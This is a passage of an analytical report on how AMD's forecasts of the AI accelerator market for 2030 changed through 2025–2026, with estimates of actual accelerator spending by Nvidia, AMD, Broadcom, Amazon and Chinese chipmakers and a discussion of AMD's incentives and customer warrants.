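Hu repeated the $120 billion figure in June, and seven weeks later AMD nearly doubled it. She was probably giving the published number while AMD prepared a new one, since companies tend to save such changes for results and large events, though AMD's view may have changed that fast. Similarly, Papermaster repeated the $500 billion forecast in the autumn of 2025, a month before AMD replaced it. An AMD executive repeating a forecast between such announcements is therefore only weak evidence that AMD still believes it.

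The CPU revisions also suggest how uncertain the accelerator forecast is. AMD's CPU figures all describe the same product in the same year, whereas its accelerator figures changed in end year and scope. AMD also knows the CPU market unusually well, and had 46% of that market's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mercury Research. Yet its estimate for 2030 rose 3.7-fold in about eight months. AMD has far less experience selling accelerators and a much smaller share of sales, so there is little reason to think its forecast for the 2030 accelerator market is more accurate.

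CPUs are still a small addition to the total. By AMD's July figures, buyers spent 13 cents on server CPUs for every dollar they spent on accelerators in 2025, and AMD expects them to spend 16 cents in 2030.

### October 2026: nearly $1.5 trillion

Su gave the most recent of these figures in her keynote at the OCP Global Summit on 12 October. The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) covered it in *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026). The article's opening sentence puts the accelerator market at $1.5 trillion in 2030, but a later one puts it close to that amount. 张 also wrote "close to". Both articles quote Su directly on CPUs but paraphrase her on accelerators, so her exact wording for "nearly $1.5 trillion" is uncertain.

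The difference from July is at most $100 billion. AMD may have raised its forecast again, or Su may have been giving the July figure loosely.

Su's remarks about CPUs suggest that she was loosely restating AMD's accelerator forecast rather than raising it. In October she said the CPU market would exceed $200 billion in 2030, although AMD's own slide had put it at about $220 billion. This was not a cut, because Outlook Business reported that she had also said she expected server CPUs to pass $200 billion in July, at the event where AMD showed the slide. She evidently does not keep to the published figures when she speaks. She also told the October audience that AMD had raised its CPU forecast three times in nine months. She would probably have mentioned an increase for accelerators too, but neither article reports that she did.

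(The count of three is itself loose. The announcements of May and July make two. Su may have included the 18% growth rate from November 2025, since 张 wrote that people had expected single-digit growth a year earlier, but those three steps would take eleven months.)

However, "nearly $1.5 trillion" would be an unusual way to round $1.4 trillion. It suggests a figure like $1.45 or $1.48 trillion, whereas "more than $200 billion" is a natural way to say $220 billion. AMD's estimate may have risen a little over the summer, or it may have been close to $1.45 trillion all along, which could fairly be described as either "about $1.4 trillion" or "nearly $1.5 trillion".

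The October figure seems more likely to be a restatement, perhaps with a small upward drift. AMD gave no new value for 2025 or new growth rate with it, so it cannot replace the July forecast for comparison with spending. The choice makes little difference before 2030 anyway. A market growing steadily from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2030 would be $670 billion in 2028, compared with $643 billion on the July path. Both paths fit the "more than 45%" growth on AMD's slide.

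## What AMD gains from a large market forecast

AMD uses its market forecasts to tell investors how large its business could become. It multiplies the size of a market by the share it hopes to win, so a higher forecast raises AMD's possible revenue even if the share stays the same. Prickett Morgan said in July 2026 that optimism about such growth is part of Su's job.

### From market share to revenue

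AMD published several market-share and revenue targets with its $1 trillion forecast in November 2025. CRN Asia reported that Su saw a "very clear path" to a double-digit share of the data center AI market. AMD (2025) aimed to take more than 50% of server CPU revenue and to grow its data center AI revenue by more than 80% a year, both over three to five years. TrendForce's *AMD’s AI Chips Power Data Center Revenue* also reported AMD's target of $100 billion in annual data center chip revenue within five years.

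Su's double-digit share was of data center AI alone, whereas the $100 billion is 10% of a $1 trillion market that also includes ordinary server CPUs. The table applies the lowest shares that would meet AMD's targets to its market forecasts for 2030, in billions of dollars. The November accelerator figure is an upper limit that includes networking chips.

| | Share | Market, November 2025 forecast | AMD revenue | Market, July 2026 forecast | AMD revenue |
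|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10% | 940 | 94 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Server CPUs | 50% | 60 | 30 | 220 | 110 |
| Total | | | 124 | | 250 |

Under the November forecast, these shares would bring AMD up to $124 billion in 2030, more than the $100 billion target, probably because AMD expected to pass $100 billion before 2030. Quartr's *AMD (AMD) Financial Analyst Day 2025 summary* puts starting data center revenue at about $16 billion. At 60% growth a year, that would pass $100 billion in just under four years and reach about $168 billion after five.

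AMD would probably take longer to reach a double-digit share. The Next Platform estimates AMD's 2025 GPU sales at $6.2 billion. If they grew 80% a year, they would reach $36 billion in 2028, about 8% of the accelerator and networking market implied by AMD's forecast, and $117 billion in 2030, about 12%.

Applying the same shares to AMD's July forecasts doubles its implied 2030 revenue to $250 billion, though AMD has not set that as a target. Analysts make similar calculations. According to Webull's *AMD Sets Ambitious AI, Earnings Goals Through 2030*, Vivek Arya of Bank of America calculated that a double-digit share could bring AMD more than $100 billion.

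The calculation may also mix two kinds of revenue. AMD's AI revenue target covers "products and systems" from Instinct, its line of data center GPUs, while its market forecast covers only chips. If AMD counts the full price of a Helios rack as AI revenue, it could reach $94 billion with less than 10% of the chip market.

A large market does not make AMD's share of it any easier to win. In Reuters' *AMD shares rise as investors cheer AI-driven revenue growth targets* (2025), Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein called AMD's growth targets "somewhat aggressive/aspirational" because the company was still a marginal AI supplier and needed Helios to change that. Several other analysts thought the targets attainable and pointed to AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Oracle. *AMD’s Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being “Short-Sighted” About AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AMD forecast revenue growth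 of more than 80% for 2027. A year earlier, it had targeted 35% a year for the whole company.

### Share prices on forecast days

AMD's share price has moved more on customer deals and general market news than on the day of its $1 trillion forecast.

| Date | AMD shares | News |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | up about 24% | OpenAI agreement |
| 11 November 2025 | down 1.8% by mid-afternoon | $1 trillion forecast, product plans, revenue and earnings targets |
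| 12 November 2025 | up 7% | first full trading day after the analyst event |
| 24 February 2026 | up 8% | Meta agreement |
| 5 November 2026 | down 17% | market-wide sell-off |

The first figure is an estimate. AMD's share price was $164.67 on the last trading day before the OpenAI deal, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*, and $237.52 on the day of the analyst event, according to Investing.com's *AMD aims to expand data center, AI leadership with 35% revenue CAGR* (2025). Reuters reported a 16% gain since 6 October, which implies a price of about $205 at the end of 6 October.

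Cherney reported the $1 trillion forecast and the 1.8% fall in AMD's shares in the same article, so the forecast was public that afternoon and had not lifted the shares. Reuters linked the next day's rise to the $100 billion revenue target. Investors may have cared more about AMD's own sales than the size of the market, or they may have needed until the next day to work out what the larger market meant for AMD.

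The effect of the July 2026 forecast would be even harder to isolate. On 20 July AMD (2026) announced that Microsoft would install Helios racks, and two days later it announced the Anthropic partnership. On 23 July it launched Helios and new server CPUs alongside its forecasts. Su's October keynote also combined a forecast with product news. 财联社 reported that she introduced a new rack for AI agents and said Helios had reached its first customers. AMD's shares had risen 182% for the year by 14 October, according to 金融界's *年内暴涨182%！AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”* (2026), but that gain covers nine months of news.

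The fall on 5 November 2026 came two days after AMD reported record revenue, and AMD had not changed its forecast for 2030. Ehsan noted that the main index of chip stocks fell 12% that day and that reporters blamed fears of AI regulation and a data center slowdown.

Even on a day when a forecast was the only news, a rise in AMD's share price would show only that investors expected higher profits from the company. It would not be independent evidence about the market in 2030, because investors get part of their information about that market from AMD.

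### AMD's equity ties with its customers

Two of AMD's largest AI customers can become major shareholders. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI earns the shares in installments, starting after delivery of the first gigawatt of GPUs, and earns the full amount only if it buys 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600 for the last installment, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions. The warrant expires in October 2030.

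AMD described the warrant in the contract as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make large purchases. OpenAI's binding commitment covered only the first gigawatt.

In February 2026, AMD announced a similar agreement with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts, with a warrant for up to 160 million shares (AMD, 2026). Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* put the highest share price target at $600 here too, and questioned whether Meta had committed firmly enough to justify the new shares. Investors cannot check this in detail because AMD redacted the exact conditions for both warrants in its filings, as ABI Research pointed out.

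Meta's warrants could be worth almost as much as the chips it buys. Fortune (2026) valued the Meta agreement at up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. That fits the "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" that Hu expected, according to MarketBeat. At $600 a share, the 160 million shares that Meta could buy for $1.6 million would be worth $96 billion.

The two warrants together could add about 20% to the roughly 1.63 billion shares AMD had in November 2025, diluting its other shareholders. In return, those shareholders would own part of a company with much higher sales. Customers would get the last shares only after the share price had reached $600. Ehsan gives a 52-week peak of $658.52, so the price has already been that high, though AMD closed at $404.40 on 5 November 2026.

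In July 2026, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future" as part of an agreement for up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs. After the Meta deal, ABI Research had contrasted AMD's warrants with Nvidia's "circular" deals, in which the chip seller buys a stake in its customer. The Anthropic deal is structured like Nvidia's. At Meta's price per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would cost about $33 billion, so AMD's investment could cover up to 15% of the purchase.

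### Customers' plans as evidence

Su told the July audience that AMD kept changing its market figures "based on what our customers are saying", according to a transcript of her keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). Customers such as OpenAI and Meta know their own budgets, building schedules and computing needs better than any outside analyst. AMD also sees plans that several large buyers would not show to the public or to each other.

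However, AMD's customers are not independent sources. OpenAI and Meta profit if AMD's share price rises, and Anthropic is due to receive money from AMD. At a Bank of America conference in June 2026, Hu acknowledged that OpenAI and Meta would share the gains from higher revenue and a higher share price (AMD, 2026).

The warrants probably distort AMD's view of its own market share more than they distort OpenAI's and Meta's plans. Each company has to buy the chips to earn AMD shares, and it would make little sense to buy 6 gigawatts of unneeded GPUs for a stake in AMD. But the warrants do give both companies a reason to buy from AMD instead of Nvidia, which would raise AMD's sales without changing the world total. If AMD treated the growth in its own orders as typical of the whole market, its forecast would be too high.

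Scarcity can also inflate customers' plans. A buyer who fears a shortage may ask several suppliers for more chips than it needs, and each supplier then counts the same demand. At the June conference Arya suggested that TSMC, which makes chips for AMD and most of its rivals, limited this double counting because everyone had to go to the same source. Matt Ramsay, who had moved from TD Cowen to head AMD's investor relations, agreed that TSMC was disciplined and said it looked two or three levels deep into the customer base to find the real demand before adding capacity. TSMC would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand, so its caution is a useful check on forecasts, though mainly for the next few years.

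TSMC's checks cannot rule out a mistake that all the buyers share. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all base their plans on the expectation that people and businesses will use much more AI. If that expectation is wrong, their plans and AMD's forecast will all be wrong. Agreement among five customers is therefore not much better evidence than the view of one.

### What restrains AMD

The law does little to discourage high forecasts. AMD's forward-looking statements, including its market estimates, fall under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, as AMD noted in its July slides. The act protects a company from most investor lawsuits over wrong forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and gives meaningful warnings. AMD also accepts no general duty to update its forecasts, so it can leave an old one in place after its expectations change.

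AMD's commitments to suppliers are a stronger restraint, because if AMD overestimates demand, it may have to pay for wafers and memory it cannot use. Hu said in June that AMD had to start talking to suppliers one or two years before it began shipping the MI450 series, the GPUs in Helios, in 2026. She said AMD was already planning for 2028 and had a good view of demand in 2027 "and beyond". According to 金融界, Su said in October that AMD needed more advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC makes its chips) and was planning supply three to five years ahead.

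Some of that risk is visible in AMD's accounts. Its inventory grew 35% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD Data Center Revenue Nearly Doubles as MI450 Ramp Drives Record Q3* (2026). AMD expected revenue to rise 27% the next quarter, so most of the added inventory may be for those sales. Ehsan warned that the inventory would become a problem if customers delayed their orders.

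These commitments are good evidence that AMD believes its forecast for the next two or three years, but much weaker evidence that it believes its forecast for 2030. AMD orders wafers for its own expected sales and can adjust those orders each year. It would not lose money directly if the world spent $900 billion on accelerators in 2030 instead of $1.4 trillion, provided it had seen the shortfall coming.

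A chip company can also lose money by expecting too little demand, because it orders too few wafers and, in a shortage, loses sales to its rivals. Hu said in June that supply was tight and that AMD could sell everything it could get in 2026 and 2027. AMD therefore has a business reason to plan for a large market, apart from any wish to impress investors.

AMD also has a reputation to protect. Su meets many of the same analysts every quarter, and in July she could tell her audience that the $500 billion forecast now "looks conservative". She could not say that after a large miss. But AMD has replaced each of its main forecasts within about 13 months, roughly three years or more before the year the forecast was for, so she has never had to defend one once that year arrived.

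## What was actually spent on AI accelerators

Buyers spent between $155 billion and $199 billion on AI accelerators in 2025, roughly four and a half times as much as in 2023. The range is wide because no large seller publishes its accelerator sales separately. Nvidia combines them with sales of other server hardware, AMD with sales of server CPUs, and Google and Amazon do not disclose what they pay for the chips they design.

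The table gives low and high estimates in billions of dollars. It uses the definition Su gave in January 2024, which covers accelerator chips and the memory packaged with them but not servers or networks.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, full-year estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 30–35 | 82–97 | 132–156 | 243–299 |
| AMD | 0–1 | 5 | 6–8 | 15 |
| Broadcom's custom chips, mostly for Google | 3–8 | 8 | 13 | 13–39 |
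| Amazon's custom chips | not estimated | 1–2 | 4 | 4–13 |
| Huawei and Cambricon | not estimated | 0–5 | 0–18 | 0–39 |
| Total | 33–44 | 97–117 | 155–199 | 275–405 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Nvidia accounts for about four-fifths of 2025 spending, so how its revenue is counted matters more than everything else in the table combined.

### Nvidia's data center revenue

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025. To convert each fiscal year to a calendar year, the calculation below removes the January at the end and adds the one just before the start. Nvidia does not publish monthly sales, so the calculation counts January's sales as a third of those for the quarter from November to January.

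Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so its data center revenue for calendar 2025 has to be estimated from fiscal-year figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, gives $131.4 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported $75.2 billion for February to April, up 21% from the previous quarter, which implies about $62.2 billion for the quarter to January 2026 and $193.6 billion for the fiscal year. A third of that last quarter, $20.7 billion, is subtracted because it belongs to January 2026. NVIDIA (2025) reported $39.1 billion for the quarter to April 2025, up 10% from the previous quarter, which implies about $35.5 billion for the quarter to January 2025. A third of that, $11.8 billion, is added for January 2025, giving about $184.7 billion for the calendar year.

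193.6 − 20.7 + 11.8 = $184.7 billion

Using the fiscal year without this correction would have overstated the 2025 figure by $9 billion. The same method gives the figures for the other years, in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | 43 | 110 | 185 | 293 |
| of which compute | 35 | 97 | 156 | 225–235 |
| of which networking | 8 | 13 | 29 | 58–68 |

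The figures for 2023 and 2024 depend on two rougher estimates. Subtracting Zafar's upper estimate of Nvidia's 2023 sales, $29 billion, from the fiscal year's $47.5 billion leaves about $18.5 billion for the quarter to January 2024. The estimate for the quarter to January 2023 is fiscal 2023's quarterly average, $3.75 billion. An error of $2 billion in either would change a year's total by less than $1 billion.

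Networking, which AMD's accelerator forecasts leave out, was 16% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2025, based on figures in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Two quarters later it was almost 20%.

Nvidia's May release was the last to divide data center revenue into compute and networking. The company now divides it by type of customer, so the table's figures for May to October 2026 are estimates based on an assumed networking share of 20% to 25%. The difference between 20% and 25% is about $10 billion over the two quarters, more than AMD's GPU sales in all of 2025.

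### How much of Nvidia's compute revenue is accelerators

Nvidia's compute revenue is the closest published figure to its accelerator sales, but it is somewhat too high. Epoch AI notes that it also includes CPUs, the links between chips, software and rented computing. Software and rentals made up only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Server parts inflate the figure more. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100 GPUs, Nvidia's main product in 2023 and 2024, sold for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone.

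Most buyers of that generation got their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which bought the GPUs from Nvidia. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, so the non-GPU parts of those servers accounted for less than 10% of that revenue.

That share may have grown since. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly comes in racks of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Its successor, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of Nvidia's November 2026 call with analysts. Blackwood (2026) noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that such systems combine processors, memory, networking and other components in one sale. Nvidia also sells its newest CPU separately, for running AI agents.

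Unit sales provide a check. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, for $100 billion. He said it had also shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs, which he counted as 6 million because each contains two chips. Both figures ran to October 2025 and excluded China. Huang had earlier priced a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, so 3 million would have cost $90 billion to $120 billion, bringing the total for both generations to between $190 billion and $220 billion.

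Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2023 to October 2025 was $252 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of sales to China imply that about $23 billion of this came from chips made for that market. The GPUs Huang counted would make up between 83% and 96% of the remaining $229 billion.

The check is rough because Huang's figures are round and the $229 billion includes some older GPUs that he left out. Still, it suggests that accelerators make up most but not all of compute revenue. The low estimate for Nvidia is therefore 85% of compute revenue, and the high estimate is all of it.

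### AMD's GPU sales

AMD has occasionally disclosed revenue from its Instinct GPUs separately. That revenue was more than $5 billion in 2024, and quarterly sales of the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year.

Epoch AI estimates the rest by judging what share of AMD's data center revenue came from GPUs. Its estimates for 2025 are $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion in the first quarter, $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion in the second and $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion in the third. US export controls stopped sales of a GPU that AMD had designed for China, and demand for the MI325X was unexpectedly weak. Sales recovered once AMD introduced the MI350 series.

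If the fourth quarter matched the third, AMD sold between $5.5 billion and $7.8 billion of GPUs in 2025, a range that includes The Next Platform's estimate of $6.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates sales of only about $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024, just after the MI300X launch, so sales for all of 2023 were probably under $1 billion. For 2026, the table uses analysts' March forecast of $15 billion.

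An error of a third in AMD's figures would not change the total much. The figures will be harder to interpret once they include whole Helios racks.

### Broadcom and Google

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which completes the design and arranges manufacturing at TSMC. Broadcom reported AI chip revenue, including networking chips, of $12.2 billion in its fiscal 2024 and about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Its executives have said that custom accelerators account for 65% to 70% of that revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion for 2024 and about $13 billion for 2025.

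(Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November. The table does not adjust for this, so it slightly understates the calendar years.)

Most of this money comes from Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on TPUs in 2024, after subtracting about $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom. For 2025 it compared three methods:

- Growth in line with Google's capital expenditure would give $12 billion to $13 billion.
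- A 90% share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue would give about $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion.

The three methods give similar results, but all depend on Broadcom's revenue. The first scales up the 2024 figure, which Epoch AI derived from Broadcom's custom chip revenue. The second takes a share of that revenue, and the third uses analysts' models of what Google pays Broadcom. If Broadcom's executives had overstated the share of custom chips, the first two results would be too high, and probably the third as well.

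Broadcom's revenue includes Google's spending on TPUs, so adding the two would count the chips twice. Broadcom's figures also include Meta's own accelerator, MTIA.

Broadcom's custom chip revenue for 2023 has to be inferred. It was about 8.5% of Nvidia's compute revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and the same ratio would put it at $3 billion in 2023. The high estimate instead assumes that it did not grow between 2023 and 2024, which is unlikely given how fast the rest of the market grew.

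### Amazon and the value of a custom chip

Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it had received more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 of them to 2024 and 1.1 million to 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that each one costs Amazon about $4,000, which puts its spending on Trainium2 at $1.2 billion in 2024 and $4.4 billion in 2025. Amazon's older accelerators, Trainium1 and Inferentia, add $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion in 2024 if they cost less in proportion to their lower performance.

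Amazon designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from Marvell and Alchip. Amazon's cost of $4,000 a chip already includes what Marvell earns from this work. The table has no separate line for Marvell because adding its AI revenue would count part of Trainium's cost twice.

These amounts are what Amazon and Google paid. Similar chips from Nvidia would have cost much more, because Nvidia's prices include a larger profit margin. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of manufacturing costs and prices.

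| Chip | Cost to make | Price | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 | Google, to Broadcom |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | none | Amazon bears the cost |

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it sells chips for about four times what they cost to make. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is about 60%, so it sells them for about two and a half times their cost. At Nvidia's margin, the $13 billion of Broadcom chips in 2025 would have been worth about $21 billion, and Amazon's $4.4 billion about $18 billion.

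A performance comparison supports the figure for Amazon. Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's rated speed, and 66% of the H100's average price in 2025 is about $17,000, close to four times Trainium2's cost.

Custom chips would therefore add about $21 billion to the 2025 market if AMD values them at what a buyer would have paid Nvidia. AMD has not said how it values them. The lower figures are the right measure of actual spending, although they leave out what Google and Amazon pay their own engineers to design the chips.

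The choice also affects growth. When Google uses a TPU instead of an Nvidia GPU, total spending falls even if the amount of computing stays the same. A market measured in dollars can therefore grow slowly because buyers have found a cheaper supplier.

### Chinese accelerators

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei made about 450,000 in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, though other estimates vary a lot. The US Commerce Department put the 2025 figure at 200,000, but it may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

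Huawei's prices are harder to find than its volumes, but the accounts of a smaller rival, Cambricon, allow a rough estimate. Cambricon's 2025 sales imply an average price of about $8,500 for a chip with roughly a quarter of an H100's performance. Buyers paid about $33,000 for the equivalent of one H100, more than an H100 cost on average outside China. At that price, Huawei's 2025 production would have been worth $17 billion. Its 2024 production would have been worth about $4 billion at Cambricon's lower price that year. Cambricon's own sales were about $0.9 billion in 2025.

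Both figures for Huawei are rough. Cambricon's prices rose after the US government banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for China, and Huawei may charge its large customers less. Huawei also uses some of its own chips, which raises the same valuation problem as with Amazon.

The low total excludes all Chinese chips because it is unclear whether AMD counts a sale as "addressable" when export controls prevent AMD from competing for it. This exclusion accounts for $18 billion of the $44 billion gap between the low and high totals for 2025.

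### Spending in 2026

Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $75.2 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026 to $89.0 billion in the next quarter, NVIDIA (2026) reported in August. In November, the company reported $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, more than double the $51.2 billion that NVIDIA (2025) had reported a year earlier.

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter. If 93% of that comes from data centers, as in the previous quarter, data center revenue will be about $121 billion. The quarter has an extra week and runs to the end of January 2027, so about two-thirds of it falls in 2026, which would add about $80 billion to that year's total. Nvidia's data center revenue for 2026 would then be about $373 billion, including $285 billion to $299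 billion from compute.

On these figures, Nvidia's growth has sped up. Its calendar-year data center revenue rose by about 69% in 2025 and will roughly double in 2026.

The estimates for other sellers in 2026 are much less certain. The low estimate assumes that spending on Google's and Amazon's chips stayed at its 2025 level, which is a lower bound, not a likely outcome. Google's newest TPU, the v7, went into production in late 2025, and Epoch AI expected most of its growth to come in 2026. Each v7 costs Google about three times as much as the model it was buying for inference. If Google bought as many chips as before and all of them were v7s, its spending would triple. The high estimate applies this tripling to both Broadcom and Amazon. Spending could be even higher if Google also bought more chips.

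A figure between the two seems more likely. If Broadcom's custom-chip revenue had stayed at 8.5% of Nvidia's compute revenue, it would be about $25 billion in 2026.

The high estimate for China doubles Huawei's 2025 sales, because Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of its main chip. For Cambricon, the estimate uses the company's reported target of 500,000 chips. Companies often miss such targets, and Cambricon sold only about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025.

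Even so, the low estimate of $275 billion is fairly reliable. Nvidia's compute revenue had reached at least $225 billion by October, and the last two months of the year should add $60 billion or more. The total could fall well below $275 billion only if accelerators were a much smaller part of Nvidia's compute revenue than estimated from Huang's unit figures.

Part of the growth in 2026 comes from higher costs. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* reports that Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory. Three months later they were at $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments cover several years of supply, so they don't measure spending in 2026, but accelerator prices tend to rise when memory becomes more expensive.

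### Who bought the chips

Nvidia now reports how much of its revenue comes from hyperscalers, which it defines as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other category covers smaller AI clouds, industrial companies, other businesses and governments. Fortune (2026) gave the split for the quarter to July, and secwatch.observer gave it for the quarter to October. Two earlier quarters can be estimated from growth rates in those reports and in Peddie's article. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

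| Quarter | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 35 | 16 | 31% |
| February–April 2026 | 43 | 32 | 43% |
| May–July 2026 | 49 | 40 | 45% |
| August–October 2026 | 60 | 48 | 44% |

Hyperscalers spent about $152 billion on Nvidia's data center products from February to October 2026, and other buyers spent $120 billion. In August, Nvidia's finance chief said the split was roughly even, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...* (2026).

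The capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta is therefore an incomplete guide to accelerator sales. An estimate based only on those companies would have missed about 31% of Nvidia's sales in late 2025 and about 44% a year later. It would also have understated growth, because Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71% over that year while its sales to everyone else almost tripled.

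The groups overlap. Peddie reported that some of the growth in the second category came from hyperscalers running AI clouds. A hyperscaler can also rent computing from a smaller cloud company, which then records the capital expenditure. Adding the hyperscaler's rent to that expenditure would count the same chips twice.

AlphaSense reported that Nvidia expected frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, to account for about 15% of its data center revenue this fiscal year. That would be about $59 billion if Nvidia meets its outlook. These labs used to rely mostly on cloud companies for computing, but some are starting to build their own data centers.

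### The accelerator share of capital expenditure

Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how different capital expenditure and accelerator spending can be. Its capital expenditure rose from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 billion and $93 billion in 2025. TPUs accounted for about 14% of it in both years. (The steady share is partly a product of the method, because one of Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 assumed that TPU spending had grown as fast as capital expenditure.)

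Google also buys Nvidia GPUs, so all accelerators made up more than 14% of Alphabet's capital expenditure. The Next Platform's 2024 cost ratios put accelerators at $100 of every $240 spent on a networked cluster. This suggests a maximum of about 42% of capital expenditure, even if Alphabet had spent nothing on land, buildings or ordinary servers. For 2025 that would be $38 billion, including $12 billion to $13 billion of TPUs.

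The true share must have been below that, since Alphabet did build data centers. It is also probably lower at Google than at a company that buys only from Nvidia, because a TPU costs much less than a comparable GPU, while the server, network and building around it are not cheaper to the same degree. One company's ratio of accelerator spending to capital expenditure therefore can't safely be applied to the others.

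Capital expenditure can also rise a year or more before accelerator purchases do, because a company pays for land and construction before it installs any chips. Once the buildings are finished, accelerator spending can grow faster than capital expenditure for a while.

Custom chips may soon be harder to assign to a buyer as well. Epoch AI currently attributes every TPU to Google, but Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic. Those chips would still be counted once in Broadcom's revenue, but an estimate based on Google's capital expenditure would leave them out.

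### Sales that Nvidia helps to finance

Nvidia helps some of its customers buy its chips. Peddie reported that Nvidia had $29 billion of agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's own cloud service mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold and then rented back. Nvidia has also invested heavily in AI companies. Its holdings in private companies and other securities without a public market rose from $22 billion to $51 billion between January and July 2026.

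In the largest arrangement, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia expects the first guarantees to take effect in its fiscal 2029, so they can't have inflated the sales figures for 2026.

The table correctly includes GPUs that cloud companies bought with borrowed money, because those are real sales. But sales financed by Nvidia are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers paying with their own profits, and they could fall quickly if Nvidia withdrew its support.

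Nvidia also records revenue before its customers pay. In the quarter to July 2026, the money customers owed it rose from $41 billion to $63 billion, or from 45 to about 60 days of sales. This could reflect slower payment or a large number of deliveries late in the quarter. Nvidia did not say which in its August release.

### Epoch AI's count of chips

Epoch AI has also counted accelerators by computing power, using the H100 as its unit. It estimates that the companies it covers sold more than 10 million H100 equivalents in 2025, about half of all they had ever sold. Dividing the high total of $199 billion by 10 million gives an average of at most about $20,000 per H100 equivalent.

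An actual H100 sold for an average of about $25,600 that year, so the two estimates are consistent if other accelerators cost less for the same performance. Some clearly did, such as Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI counts one and a half Trainium2 chips as equal to one H100, and that many cost Amazon about $6,000.

This is only a partial check on the table, because Epoch AI derived most of its Nvidia and AMD chip counts from the same revenue figures. Outside estimates can be far off when a company discloses little. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images of data centers and other evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. For Nvidia, which discloses more, Epoch AI's count of Blackwell GPUs was only about 15% below Huang's.

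Outside analysts also disagree about how many older chips Amazon installed in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon installed 1.3 million accelerators that year, which would include about 1 million older chips after subtracting Trainium2. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 200,000. Because the older chips were cheap, the difference changes the 2024 total by only about $1 billion.

Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data center has switched them on. Chipmakers count revenue in much the same way, so spending on accelerators in a given year includes some chips that weren't used until the next year.

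Epoch AI's count and the table both omit a few companies. Microsoft has installed some of its own Maia chips but has published little about them. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators. The start-up Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. Nvidia has since taken over much of Groq's business and now sells a Groq accelerator. Epoch AI thinks all the companies it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of spending is probably even smaller, since their known sales targets total only a few billion dollars a year.

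## How other forecasts of the same dates compare

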